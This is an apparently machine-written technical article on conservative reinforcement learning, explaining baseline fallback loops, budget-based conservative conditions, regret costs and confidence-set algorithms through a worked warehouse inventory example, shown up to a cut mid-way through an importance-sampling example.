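# Conservative deep reinforcement learning with a learning agent, an off-policy evaluator and a fallback to a baseline policy

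## Learning on a live system with a trusted policy in reserve

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. Its mistakes are harmless in a game or a simulator, but on a live system, such as a company's stock control or a recommendation service, they lose the company money or customers. The company usually has an existing rule that already does the job tolerably well. Conservative reinforcement learning lets the program learn on the live system, provided that its results never fall much below those of the existing rule.

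*Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) sets out a general design for learning on a live system with a trusted policy in reserve. A learning algorithm proposes a new policy, and a separate evaluator estimates from past data how well it would perform. That estimate is lowered to allow for uncertainty. If the result is too low, the trusted policy runs instead.

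### A warehouse with a working rule

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) uses a small inventory problem from a 1994 textbook as a test case. A warehouse stocks one product and has room for six items. At the start of each month, the manager checks the stock and decides how many items to order. Customers then buy a random number. An order costs 4 plus 2 per item, storage costs 1 per item, and each sale brings in 8. So a manager who has two items, orders two more and sells three pays 8 for the order and 4 for storage, takes in 24 from sales, and ends the month 12 ahead with one item left.

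The stock level is the *state* of the system, the number of items ordered is the *action*, and the month's profit is the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for every state. The warehouse already has a *baseline policy*, written π_b, which orders enough to bring the stock back to four whenever fewer than four items remain. It works, but it isn't the best available. *Conservative Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling* (Azize and Gaizi, 2021) uses the same problem and gives the best policy as waiting until fewer than three items remain and then filling the warehouse to six. With all rewards rescaled to between 0 and 1, Garcelon and colleagues put the best policy at 0.603 a month and the baseline at 0.565. If demand is equally likely to be any number from zero to six, the prices above give an average monthly profit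 of 8.00 for the baseline and 9.48 for the best policy.

An *episode* is a stretch of steps after which the system goes back to a starting state. For the warehouse, let it be a year, at the end of which the manager resets the stock. The record of one episode, with its states, actions and rewards in order, is a *trajectory*, and the sum of its rewards is the *return*. Returns vary with the luck of the year's demand. The *value* of a policy π is its expected return, the average over all the years that might have happened:

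J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H]

Here H is the number of steps, which is twelve in the example. Leaving aside the effect of the opening stock, the baseline is worth about 96 a year and the best policy about 114. Many texts shrink later rewards by a discount factor. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length survey, explains that this factor can be set to 1 when the length of an episode is known in advance. Daoudi and colleagues use the undiscounted sum of rewards in their theory and a discounted sum with neural networks.

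### Why the learner starts below the baseline

If the manager knew how likely each level of demand was, a short calculation would give the best policy, with no need for learning. The warehouse's records can't supply all of these probabilities, because under the baseline the warehouse starts every month with four items and so never sells more than four. The records look the same whether customers wanted four, five or six, and even ten years of them would not show what happens with six items on the shelf. *Coverage* is the extent to which logged data contain the states and actions that some other policy would visit. Here, coverage is poor for the policy the manager wants to find.

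The same records are *on-policy* data for the baseline, which generated them, and *off-policy* data for every other policy. The distinction is slightly blurred in practice. *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2019), for example, describes a learner that trains on a store of its own recent experience as near on-policy. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates the value of one policy from data that other policies collected, so it is limited by the coverage of those data.

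So somebody has to order six items to find out what happens. *Exploration* means choosing actions for the information they bring, even if that means giving up some reward. Early on, the learner can hardly tell a good order from a bad one, and Garcelon and colleagues describe it as trying out options almost at random. In the warehouse, ordering a random amount every month earns about 6.56 a month on average, 18 per cent less than the baseline. Over a year, a learner that did this would earn about 79, compared with 96 for the baseline.

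*Regret* is the total return lost compared with running the best policy from the start. A year of random orders adds about 35 to it, and a year of the baseline adds about 18. Over a long enough period, the learner has less regret than the baseline, because it loses nothing further once it finds the best policy, while the baseline keeps losing 18 a year. But a company has to get through the first years, and the gain over the baseline can be smaller in practice than in this example. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) reports that a learned ordering policy earned between 0.79 and 5.68 per cent more than a rule that orders up to a fixed target, with larger gains where deliveries take longer. If a learned policy earns 2 per cent more than the baseline and random ordering earns 18 per cent less, recovering the loss from one month of random ordering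 takes nine months of the learned policy.

Garcelon and colleagues also measured how often learners without any constraint fall too far behind the baseline. On a small grid, where the learner must reach a goal without stepping into a pit, the unconstrained learner's cumulative performance was more than 5 per cent below the baseline's for 83 per cent of the first 300 episodes. On a problem of maintaining a machine with several components, the unconstrained learner exceeded the permitted loss 53 per cent of the time over the first 140,000 steps, and the whole machine broke down several times. The 53 per cent is partly due to a very strict limit, which allowed a loss of only a thousandth of the baseline's performance, but the breakdowns would have happened under a looser limit too.

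A firm that can simulate its system can instead let the policy make its early mistakes in simulation. In *DeepStock*, Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe a learned policy that, as of October 2025, handles replenishment for every product on Alibaba's shopping platform Tmall, over a million combinations of product and warehouse. They trained it by replaying historical demand through a simple model of the stock. They also built in the long-established rule of ordering the difference between a target stock level and the stock already on hand or on its way, with the neural network setting the target. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Alibaba now holds less inventory for the same level of service than it did under the previous system, which was already well tuned.

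Replay works here because customers would mostly have wanted the same goods whatever Alibaba had ordered, though Xie and colleagues had to extrapolate the missing demand where a product had sold out. A recommendation service can't rely on replay in this way, because what its users click depends on what it shows them. Azize and Gaizi give recommendation as their example of a system where the agent can't learn before deployment. The conservative design is most useful for such systems, and the warehouse is the example here only because its arithmetic is simple enough to work through.

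### The loop

Daoudi and colleagues present the whole design as one short algorithm, which starts with a baseline policy, a learning agent and an evaluator and runs as follows.

1. The baseline policy runs, and the agent stores the resulting trajectories.
2. Using the stored data, the learning agent proposes a *candidate policy* for the next episode.
3. From the same data, the evaluator produces a *pessimistic estimate* for the candidate and for the policies that have already run: an estimate low enough that the true value is unlikely to be below it.
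4. The agent tests the *conservative condition*, which requires that the summed values of all policies so far, the candidate's included, stay at or above a chosen fraction of what the baseline would have earned.
5. If the test succeeds, the candidate runs for one episode. If it fails, the baseline runs; this is the *fallback*.
6. The agent stores the new trajectory, whichever policy produced it, and returns to step 2.

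The warehouse example shows how this works, using invented estimates. Suppose the manager will accept a loss of one tenth of the baseline's performance, and the learner proposes the fill-to-six policy straight away. Because there is so little data on full shelves, the evaluator's estimate of 110 has a margin of error of 35, which makes the pessimistic estimate 75. The first year requires 0.9 × 96 = 86.4, so the candidate fails and the baseline runs. In the second year, the baseline's 96 from the first year plus the candidate's 75 gives 171, just short of the required 172.8, so the baseline runs again. In the third year, the total is 96 + 96 + 75 = 267, which exceeds the required 259.2, so the candidate runs.

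The evaluation of the candidate did not improve in the meantime, because two more years of running the baseline added no data about full shelves. The candidate was deployed because the baseline years had built up enough of a margin to cover a bad outcome. A good candidate can therefore wait a long time for reasons unrelated to its quality. Once it has run for a year, the store contains data from months that began with five or six items, and the next estimate can be much tighter.

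The algorithm tests a candidate policy before the episode and has no step for stopping it once it is running. That is tolerable for a warehouse that can absorb one poor year, but the algorithm would be a poor fit for a system that a single bad episode can destroy.

### Three building blocks

Daoudi and colleagues name three building blocks: a learning agent, an off-policy evaluation method, and a way to measure the uncertainty of the estimates. The agent itself need not be cautious, because the evaluation method and the uncertainty measure together produce the pessimistic estimate used in the loop.

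| Building block | What it receives | What it passes on | Versions in the 2023 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning agent | Stored trajectories | A candidate policy | DQN; a variant of SAC |
| Evaluation method | A target policy and stored trajectories | An estimate of that policy's value | Fitted Q-evaluation |
| Uncertainty measure | Repeated estimates from resampled data | A margin to subtract | Bootstrapping; an ensemble |

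DQN and SAC are widely used learning algorithms based on neural networks. DQN chooses among a few separate actions, while SAC handles continuous ones, such as the force on a joint. Fitted Q-evaluation uses regression on logged steps to estimate the expected return from each state and action under a given policy. Bootstrapping repeats the regression on random resamples of the data, and an ensemble repeats it on random subsets. The spread of the results indicates how far off the estimate could be.

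To judge a candidate, the evaluator and the uncertainty measure need only a set of trajectories and the *target policy*, meaning the policy under evaluation. They don't depend on how the learner produced that policy, so one can replace DQN with another algorithm, or with a person who writes ordering rules by hand, without changing the rest of the design.

The claim holds for fitted-Q evaluators. Evaluators that use importance sampling, which reweights old trajectories by how likely the target policy was to produce them, often also need the policies that collected the data. This is one reason Daoudi and colleagues avoid importance sampling in large problems. The evaluator and the uncertainty measure are also more closely tied to each other than to the learner, because both measures they tried run the evaluator many times. They recommend a learning algorithm that can use off-policy data. Without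 one, the loop still runs, but the learner gains little from the baseline's trajectories, which are the only data available at the start.

The evaluator's results also depend on the learner, whatever the interface between them, because the learner determines which policies are evaluated. A policy that differs only slightly from the baseline visits states that the data cover well, while an unfamiliar policy gets a wide margin of error and, quite possibly, a long run of fallbacks. Replacing the learner can therefore greatly change how often the candidate runs, even though the test stays formally the same.

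### Where the design came from

The basic design predates the 2023 paper. Garcelon and colleagues extended the conservative condition from simpler decision problems to reinforcement learning, and their appendix already has a loop that computes a policy, estimates its value pessimistically, and runs the baseline if the condition fails. Their learner had to be optimistic, meaning that it favours whatever policy might turn out best given what is still unknown. Their pessimistic estimates came from an explicit model of the system, which is practical mainly when the states and actions fit in a table.

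In a 2021 preprint, Azize and Gaizi dropped the model. They added the conservative test to OPTIMIST, an algorithm that explores policies directly and estimates each policy's performance from the trajectories of the others. *Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling*, by Papini, Metelli and colleagues (2019), introduced OPTIMIST. Azize and Gaizi ran their version on the warehouse for 10,000 steps, with a permitted loss of one tenth, and averaged the results over 20 runs. OPTIMIST on its own did worse than the baseline throughout, because the implementation they used could represent only linear policies and the best ordering policy has a threshold. With the test added, results stayed close to the baseline's. This is evidence that the test can limit the losses from a learner that fails, but it is little evidence about learning, since neither version found a good policy.

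Both authors then joined Daoudi, Formoso and Garcelon for the 2023 paper, whose first half develops the idea into COPTIMIST, an algorithm with proofs. Daoudi and colleagues acknowledge that it does not scale to large problems: searching for the most promising policy becomes cumbersome, the width of the confidence intervals may be intractable to compute, and the method needs policies with similar trajectories. In the second half, they keep the structure but allow any learning algorithm to propose policies and any suitable evaluator and uncertainty measure to produce the pessimistic estimate. The guarantee does not automatically carry over, because most off-policy evaluators have no provable bounds on their errors.

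The more recent *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) also uses value estimates to switch between a learned policy and a fallback. Here, though, the fallback must reliably bring the system to a goal and need not earn much reward along the way. The paper uses "base policy" to mean the learned policy, not the trusted one, as readers of the conservative literature might expect.

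## The conservative condition and its budget

The manager in the warehouse example accepts a loss of one tenth of the baseline's performance. To make this exact, the manager has to choose the period over which to measure the loss, and decide whether bad luck counts against the agent. Daoudi and colleagues measure the loss over the agent's whole history, and they leave luck out by using values instead of returns. After every episode k, the policies run so far must satisfy

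J(π₁) + J(π₂) + … + J(π_k) ≥ (1 − α) · k · J(π_b)

The left side adds up the values of the policies that ran, including the baseline whenever the agent fell back to it. The right side is what k episodes of the baseline would earn on average, reduced by a fraction α between 0 and 1, called the *slack*. With α = 0.1, the agent must keep at least 90% of the baseline's performance, and a smaller α is stricter.

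The condition applies after every episode, so good performance later can't make up for a violation early on. It only has to hold with high probability, because the agent chooses its policies using random data, which may always be unrepresentative. If the permitted failure probability is 5 per cent, about 95 of 100 repetitions of the whole learning process should run without any violation.

### How the agent builds up and spends the budget

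The *budget* after k episodes is the left side of the condition minus the right side:

B_k = J(π₁) + J(π₂) + … + J(π_k) − (1 − α) · k · J(π_b)

The condition holds as long as the budget is not negative. In terms of true values, which are easier to follow here than the agent's pessimistic estimates, each new episode changes the budget by J(π_k) − (1 − α) J(π_b). An episode with the baseline therefore adds α J(π_b) to the budget, while an episode with a policy worth less than (1 − α) J(π_b) reduces it.

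In the warehouse, a baseline year adds 9.6 to the budget if α is 0.1. A year of random ordering falls about 7.4 short of the required 86.4, so one baseline year covers the shortfall. A year of the best policy, worth 114, adds 27.6, almost three times what a baseline year adds.

The agent needs (1 − α)/α baseline episodes before it can run a policy that earns nothing for one episode. That is 99 baseline episodes if α is 0.01, nine if α is 0.1 and one if α is 0.5. In their experiments, Daoudi and colleagues set α to 0.1 on a small grid, 0.2 on simulated robots and 0.5 on a car that has to climb a hill.

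### The origin in bandit problems

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) introduced the condition for multi-armed bandits. A bandit problem has no state, so the agent chooses from the same options, called arms, in every round and receives a random reward for the one it picks. The default arm, which has a mean reward of μ₀, corresponds to the baseline policy.

Wu and colleagues give the example of an invented company, Zonlex, which wants to try new content on its website but can't afford to lose more than 10 per cent of its revenue at any point. Zonlex could show the new content to a tenth of its visitors, as companies do in ordinary A/B tests. Wu and colleagues object that such a test can take very long to identify the best option when the top two are close, and that a company that stops early may miss the improvement.

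BudgetFirst is a simple method built on UCB, a standard bandit algorithm that always picks the arm whose reward could still plausibly be the highest. If UCB could lose at most R over the planned period, BudgetFirst plays the default arm until the budget reaches R and then runs UCB without restriction. Each default round adds αμ₀ to the budget, so this takes about R/(αμ₀) rounds. With μ₀ = 0.5, α = 0.1 and R = 100, the agent plays the default arm 2,000 times before it tries anything else. The default arm may be much worse than the best arm in each of those rounds, so in the worst case the method multiplies UCB's regret by a factor on the order of 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in this example. A longer planned period increases R and therefore the number of default rounds.

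In each round of their second method, Conservative UCB, UCB selects an arm, and the agent plays it if a cautious estimate of the budget would still be non-negative afterwards. Otherwise the agent plays the default arm. Exploration can therefore start as soon as the budget covers one risky round, rather than all future losses, and the agent rebuilds the budget whenever it runs low. Wu and colleagues proved that the constraint adds an amount of the order of KL/(αμ₀) to UCB's regret, where K is the number of alternative arms and L is a factor that grows only logarithmically with time. The loop of Daoudi and colleagues works the same way, with policies in place of arms.

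### Four ways to extend the condition to sequences of decisions

In a bandit problem, a bad choice affects only one round, but a bad order in the warehouse also changes next month's stock. It is therefore less obvious what the agent should add up when checking the conservative condition. Garcelon and colleagues consider four options and reject three.

The condition could use each policy's long-run average reward per step in place of an arm's mean reward, but an agent that often changes policy could then satisfy it while earning much less than the baseline. This is because a policy can earn far less than its long-run average in the months when it runs. For example, if the fill-to-six policy takes over an empty warehouse, it pays 22 for the first order and storage and sells three items on average, which leaves a profit of 2, compared with its long-run average of 9.48.

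Another is to compare the rewards that the agent actually received with those that the baseline would have received. Garcelon and colleagues call this condition impossible to achieve, because even the best policy can have an unlucky run. For example, if the baseline's returns follow a normal distribution around 100 with a standard deviation of 10, its first return is below 90 about one time in six. An allowance for luck would have to grow with the square root of time, and they reject it because the condition would keep getting looser. The problem mostly affects early episodes, though. After 100 episodes, a slack of 0.1 permits a total shortfall of 1,000, while luck moves the total by only about 100.

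"Impossible" is also too strong for some bandit problems. Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, satisfy a condition on received rewards with certainty. They assume that no reward is negative and that the default arm gives a known, constant reward. Their agent tries another arm only if its total reward would still meet the condition after a reward of zero. If the default gives 100 and α is 0.1, the agent plays it nine times before the first trial. Du and colleagues add that the default's reward may vary within a known positive range. The method depends on a fallback with a nearly guaranteed reward, which most baseline policies on live systems don't provide.

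Garcelon and colleagues also consider the expected total over all possible histories of the learning process. The agent sees only one history, so it can't estimate this average directly. It could simulate its own learning in an estimated model of the system, but the simulation's error would grow with time. A firm might not want a condition on this average anyway. If half of the possible histories lead to policies worth 130 and the other half to policies worth 60, the average of 95 satisfies the condition for a baseline worth 100, but the firm has an even chance of ending up with a policy worth 40 per cent less than the baseline.

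Wu and colleagues satisfy the condition indirectly for bandits. If the agent keeps its total reward above 90.91 per cent of the baseline's with a probability of 99 per cent, and rewards can't be negative, then its expected total is at least 0.99 × 0.9091, or 90 per cent, of the baseline's. This holds even if the agent earns nothing in the remaining histories.

Garcelon and colleagues adopt the version that treats the policies that ran as fixed and averages only over the possible outcomes of running them. This removes the luck in the rewards, counts what each policy earns from the state where it takes over, and uses quantities that the agent can estimate from its data.

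Even this version is awkward on a system that never resets. Suppose the manager has two items left and orders nothing. With no order to pay for, the expected profit that month is 10.57, compared with 8.57 under the baseline. But this leaves the shelves nearly empty. If the baseline takes over the next month, it has to place a large order and earns 5.43 on average instead of its usual 8. The condition requires 7.2 a month, so the fallback reduces the budget that month. Garcelon and colleagues conclude that an agent in this setting has to be extra careful about leaving the baseline.

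When all episodes have the same length and start from the same state, the damage can't carry over from one episode to the next. Each policy then contributes exactly its value, and the condition becomes the sum that Daoudi and colleagues use.

### A budget that never expires

If the baseline is worth 100 an episode and α = 0.1, the budget after 99 baseline episodes is 990. A policy worth nothing uses up 90 an episode, so the agent may run it 11 times in a row. The agent's total is then 9,900 over 110 episodes, exactly 90 per cent of the baseline's 11,000. It has satisfied the condition throughout, although the firm has had no income for 11 episodes. If the first 99 episodes had come from a policy worth 120, the budget would have been 2,970, enough for 33 worthless episodes.

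A sensible learner would be unlikely to do this, because the first few runs would show how bad the policy was. But the condition doesn't prevent it, and it allows a larger total loss the longer things go well. A firm that couldn't survive such a loss could cap the budget at, say, 180, which would limit the agent to two worthless episodes in a row. The original condition would still hold, since the agent would only be understating its budget, but exploration would be slower.

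### Baselines with a negative value

Wu and colleagues assume mean rewards between 0 and 1, and Daoudi and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and some maximum. Many practical tasks have negative rewards instead. For example, a delivery robot might lose a point for every second until it arrives, so all its returns are negative.

Suppose the baseline is worth −200 an episode and α is 0.1. The condition then requires 0.9 × (−200) = −180 an episode, which is better than the baseline. Every baseline episode reduces the budget by 20, so the agent violates the condition by falling back, and the shortfall grows with each episode it spends there. A baseline worth zero, such as a shop that breaks even, adds nothing to the budget, whatever α is.

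Some negative rewards are less of a problem than a negative J(π_b). The small grid on which Daoudi and colleagues test their method has a trap that gives −1, even though their theory assumes non-negative rewards. The condition still makes sense there if J(π_b) is positive, but a bad policy can use up more than (1 − α) J(π_b) of the budget in one episode.

An additive slack avoids the problem. The firm chooses an amount ε that it can afford to lose per episode, and the condition becomes

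J(π₁) + J(π₂) + … + J(π_k) ≥ k · (J(π_b) − ε)

With ε = 20, the agent in the example must average at least −220 per episode, and each baseline episode adds 20 to the budget. An episode with a policy that has a value of −300 uses 80, which is what four baseline episodes add. For a baseline with a positive value, setting ε to α J(π_b) recovers the original condition.

Adding a constant to every reward can make the baseline's value positive. If all episodes have the same length, this raises every policy's value by the same amount, so the best policy and the regret don't change, but the meaning of α does. Suppose the baseline's value is 100 and the constant adds 900 to every return. The baseline's value is now 1,000, and α = 0.1 requires 900 per episode. A policy that had a value of 0 now has a value of 900, so the agent may run it forever.

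This can happen by accident, because researchers often rescale rewards to between 0 and 1. The warehouse's monthly profit ranges from −22, for a full order with no sales, to 42, for six sales without an order. After rescaling, the baseline's profit of 8 becomes 0.469. Nine tenths of this is 0.422, which corresponds to a profit of 5, whereas the original condition required 7.2. Random ordering earns 6.56 a month, so the rescaled condition would never stop it. A firm should choose α with rewards measured in money, or choose ε and calculate α from it.

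*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) gives a version of the condition that doesn't depend on where the zero of the scale lies. In a dueling bandit, the agent shows a user two items and learns only which one the user prefers. Each item's score is the probability that it would beat the best item available. That probability depends only on the difference in quality between the two, so adding a constant to the quality of every item doesn't change the scores. This works for comparisons between items, but the equivalent for a warehouse isn't obvious.

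### Cumulative, per-episode and per-step conditions

A firm that doesn't want the agent to save up budget can apply the condition to each episode separately, so that every policy must satisfy J(π_k) ≥ (1 − α) J(π_b). The StepMix algorithm enforces such a condition in sequential problems. For bandits, Lin and Moothedath (2026), in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*, require the expected reward of every action to be at least (1 − α) times the baseline's. Since the agent can't offset a bad action with earlier good ones, it starts by adding a small random component to the baseline's action. They derive a limit on the size of this component that keeps the action within the constraint.

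A per-episode condition still permits bad episodes because it constrains only the expected return. If the baseline's expected return is 100, a policy that follows it with probability 0.9 and otherwise earns nothing has an expected return of 90. That policy satisfies the condition at α = 0.1 in every episode, even though about one episode in ten earns nothing.

Applying the condition to the reward of each step would be a mistake in most sequential problems, because it can allow bad actions and forbid good ones. The manager who orders nothing with two items left earns 2.00 more than the baseline that month, and so passes, but loses 2.57 the following month. The best policy fills an empty warehouse to six, but a per-step condition would forbid this because it costs a lot in the first month. A per-step condition only makes sense if it accounts for what the agent can still earn in the rest of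 the episode.

The condition can also be looser than the cumulative one. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) considers a manager who checks the total only every few days. The agent may fall behind between checks, as long as it catches up by the next one. The paper proves that the constraint affects regret less as the checks become rarer.

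*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies a form of the condition that is stricter over long periods. The total expected loss relative to the baseline must stay bounded or grow very slowly, and the paper's algorithm keeps it to the order of the logarithm of the number of rounds. By contrast, with a baseline worth 100 and α = 0.1, the cumulative condition permits 10 more in losses with each episode, or 10,000 after 1,000 episodes. The paper's guarantee holds on average at each fixed end date, which is weaker than a high-probability guarantee over the whole history. It also requires the baseline to sometimes use every basic component of the available actions. The warehouse's baseline never tries a full shelf, so it would not qualify if each stock level were a separate component.

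| Form | Requirement | What the agent may do after 99 baseline episodes worth 100 each, with α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | Summed values at least (1 − α) k J(π_b), after every episode | Run 11 episodes worth 0 |
| Cumulative, with checkpoints | The same, but only at set times | Run more than 11, if it can catch up before the next checkpoint |
| Per-episode | Every policy worth at least (1 − α) J(π_b) | Run any policy worth 90 or more |
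| Fixed total loss of 200 | Summed values at least k J(π_b) − 200 | Run 2 episodes worth 0 |

### Other meanings of "safe" and "conservative"

Much of the literature on safe reinforcement learning deals with a different problem, the constrained Markov decision process, in which each step has costs as well as a reward and an acceptable policy must keep the costs below a limit. The warehouse might have to serve 98 per cent of its customers, for example, even if a lower figure were more profitable. Daoudi and colleagues point out that such a constraint can change which policy is best, and it remains in force after learning has finished. The conservative condition restricts only how the agent reaches the best policy. It also doesn't protect against harm that the reward leaves out, so an agent that earns as much as the baseline satisfies the condition no matter how many customers it turns away.

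Offline safe policy improvement has the same aim as the conservative condition but doesn't let the agent experiment. It uses a fixed set of data collected by the baseline to search for a policy that is very likely to be at least as good as the baseline. This requires data with good coverage, and Garcelon and colleagues note that the baseline must have explored a good deal to provide it. The warehouse's baseline never did. Under the conservative condition, the agent can explore for itself, within the risk its budget allows.

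Conservative Q-Learning uses the word "conservative" in a different sense. It learns from logged data and deliberately keeps its value estimates low for actions that the data don't contain. It has no baseline to fall back to and no budget. Conservative policy iteration uses the word in a third sense, since it is meant to make each new policy at least as good as the previous one.

### What caution costs

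Wu and colleagues proved a lower bound on regret for bandits under the conservative condition. Over n rounds, with K alternative arms and n large enough, any algorithm that keeps its expected total at (1 − α) of the default's will in some problem have an expected regret of at least

max { K / (51.5 · α μ₀), √(Kn) / 7.2 }

The second term applies whether or not there is a constraint. With four alternative arms, μ₀ = 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, it is about 28. The first term comes from the constraint. It is 1.6 at α = 0.1 and 155 at α = 0.001, and the two terms are equal when α is about 0.0056. Under this bound, the constraint may cause very little extra regret over a long period if the slack is a few per cent, but it must cause a lot in some problems if the slack is a tenth of a per cent. These figures are minimums, and real algorithms can do much worse.

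The proof uses the condition only at the last round, so the same lower bound applies when a company checks the total only at the end. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, an algorithm that had to meet the condition only at the end still had much lower regret than Conservative UCB, because it could explore early, when Conservative UCB had no budget, but it violated the condition in the early rounds.

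The regret added by the conservative condition also depends on the problem. According to Wu and colleagues, even a very strict condition adds little regret if the default arm is close to the best and most other arms are clearly bad. The agent then loses little reward while it builds up the budget, and it quickly rules out the bad arms.

The most recent measurements of how much the constraint increases regret come from experiments by Deb and colleagues. In their main test, the agent chose from 50 items in each round, the baseline was an item ranked below 14 per cent of the others, and α was 0.05. Over 10,000 rounds, averaged over 50 simulated problems, the conservative algorithm had 1.39 times the regret of the same algorithm without the constraint. Always choosing the baseline had 3.5 times the regret of the conservative algorithm, or about 4.9 times that of the unconstrained one. The unconstrained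 algorithm fell to 84 per cent of the baseline's score and stayed below the required 95 per cent for roughly the first 100 rounds, while the conservative one never fell below 99 per cent.

In a second test, with α = 0.02 and a more complicated relation between the items' features and their quality, the conservative condition increased regret more than in the first. The conservative algorithm had 2.69 times the regret of the unconstrained one, and always choosing the baseline had 2.47 times the regret of the conservative algorithm. When Deb and colleagues relaxed α to 0.05 or more, the conservative algorithm did at least as well as the unconstrained one.

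The ratios for the baseline depend on the length of the run, because its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds while the learners' regret levels off. The baseline would compare much better over a few hundred rounds. Deb and colleagues also tuned the width of the confidence intervals on separate simulated problems. The proofs don't cover the algorithms with this tuning, so the safety figures are purely empirical.

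Dueling bandits are also a favourable case because the agent can still learn when it falls back. It shows the baseline item next to a second item to learn about, and the pair counts as safe because the condition depends only on the better of the two. In the warehouse, the agent learns little from fallback rounds, so caution will probably reduce performance more than these ratios suggest.

Much of the added regret may come from the estimates used to check the conservative condition, rather than from the condition itself. In their bandit paper with the checkpoints, Garcelon and colleagues compared ordinary UCB, Conservative UCB, and a version of Conservative UCB that could check the condition with the true mean rewards. The version with the true means had almost the same regret as UCB. Conservative UCB, which used cautious estimates, had much more and kept playing the default arm long after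 the true budget was large enough to explore.

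## Algorithms with proofs: from confidence sets to importance sampling

The agent can't calculate its true budget, so the test depends on how it estimates each policy's value and how much it subtracts for uncertainty. Garcelon and colleagues do this with an explicit model of the system, while Daoudi and colleagues reweight the returns of past episodes. Both papers give proofs that the agent will, with high probability, never violate the conservative condition. These proofs rely on strong assumptions, and some of the papers' own test problems don't satisfy them.

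### Optimism to choose, pessimism to test

For problems with episodes of fixed length, Garcelon and colleagues use the algorithm CUCBVI. It keeps a table of the average reward for each state-action pair and how often each next state followed. It uses the number of visits to each pair to calculate how far these estimates could be from the true values. The algorithm treats all models within these limits as plausible, and with high probability the true system is among them.

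A policy's optimistic value is its highest value across the plausible models, and its pessimistic value is its lowest. CUCBVI proposes the policy with the highest optimistic value, because either that policy is good or running it will soon reveal errors in the agent's table. It then tests the policy using its pessimistic value.

In practice, the algorithm doesn't search through models one by one. It works backwards from the last step of the episode and subtracts a penalty b(s, a) from every average reward:

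V_h(s) = r̂(s, a) − b(s, a) + Σ p̂(s′ | s, a) · V_{h+1}(s′)

Here a is the action that the policy takes in state s at step h, r̂ and p̂ are the averages from the table, and the value after the last step is zero. Adding b instead of subtracting it gives the optimistic value. The penalty b shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, so a policy that fills the shelves to six has a large penalty subtracted from its estimated value for every month for which the table has little data.

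These penalties are large. The warehouse has seven stock levels and seven order sizes, and we assume 1,000 episodes and a permitted failure probability of 5 per cent. After 100 visits to an entry in the table, the formula in the proof still allows an error of 0.77 in the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 6,000 visits to that entry. The published pseudocode also adds an episode to the table only if the candidate ran, so a year with the baseline increases the budget but doesn't improve the model.

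Garcelon and colleagues prove that the number of baseline episodes under CUCBVI grows only with the logarithm of the total number of steps, but the constants are enormous. For the warehouse with one-year episodes and α = 0.1, the bound on the regret that the constraint adds over 1,000 episodes is more than a trillion, while the baseline itself would lose about 456 in the same units over the same period. The theorem shows how the added regret grows, but a firm can't use it to predict how large that regret will be.

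### Problems that never reset

CUCRL2 is the version for continuing problems. An "episode" here is the stretch between two possible changes of policy. The agent again picks the policy with the best optimistic prospects, this time measured by long-run average reward, and tests it with a pessimistic estimate. Over t steps, a policy's expected total reward is at least

t · g − sp

where g is the pessimistic estimate of its long-run average and sp is an allowance for starting in a bad state. For the warehouse's baseline, the difference between the best and worst starting state is 0.651, slightly more than one month's reward on the rescaled scale.

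The agent has to subtract such an allowance for every stretch with a learned policy, because the previous policy may have left the system in a bad state. The number of stretches can grow with roughly the square root of the number of steps T. Over 70,000 steps in the warehouse, the paper's bound permits about 8,700 stretches. The agent has to run the baseline long enough to build up a budget that covers all these deductions, so the bound on the number of baseline steps also grows with √T, compared with log T for CUCBVI. Episodes that restart from the same state don't need the allowance.

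When the agent tests the candidate, it also doesn't know how long the stretch will last, because the underlying algorithm, UCRL2, ends a stretch when the visits to some state and action have doubled. CUCRL2 therefore limits each stretch to at most one step longer than the previous one, and uses that limit in the test.

Pessimism also makes the assumptions stricter. An optimistic planner can assume a quick route out of a bad state, but a pessimistic estimate has to allow for the route the policy actually takes, which may be very slow. The bound therefore contains the longest expected time, over all policies and pairs of states, to get from one state to the other, and the proof assumes that this time is finite. The theorem doesn't cover the warehouse, where this time is infinite because a manager who never orders is left with empty shelves forever. Even the baseline never reaches a stock of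 five. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid the assumption.

They nevertheless tested CUCRL2 on the warehouse, in 100 runs of 70,000 steps, and re-evaluated past policies as new data came in, which the proof doesn't allow either. At first, regret grew at the baseline's rate. The agent then alternated between the baseline and exploratory policies, and eventually behaved like unconstrained UCRL2, though it took longer to get there when α was smaller. Garcelon and colleagues counted violations during the first 15,000 steps and found none for CUCRL2 at any α, while UCRL2 violated the condition often, especially at small α. The safety result is encouraging, but 70,000 steps would take more than 5,800 years at one decision a month.

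Azize and Gaizi found that the conservative version converged only slightly more slowly than UCRL on the same problem over 10,000 steps. A table works well for one product with seven stock levels, but ten products would require 7¹⁰ states, or about 280 million.

An agent could avoid the table by using Q-learning, which directly estimates the rewards that follow each action under the best policy. Daoudi and colleagues point out that the available Q-learning algorithms give optimistic and pessimistic estimates only for the best policy. The conservative test, however, needs an estimate for whatever policy the learner proposes.

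### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* estimates a new policy's value from the returns of other policies, without a model. It weights each outcome by how much more or less often the new policy would produce it.

Suppose the old policy orders two items with probability 0.8 and four with probability 0.2, and the new policy reverses these probabilities. An order of two earns 10 and an order of four earns 15, so the new policy is worth 14. Among ten logged decisions, eight are orders of two and two are orders of four. An order of two gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and an order of four gets 0.8/0.2 = 4. The estimate is

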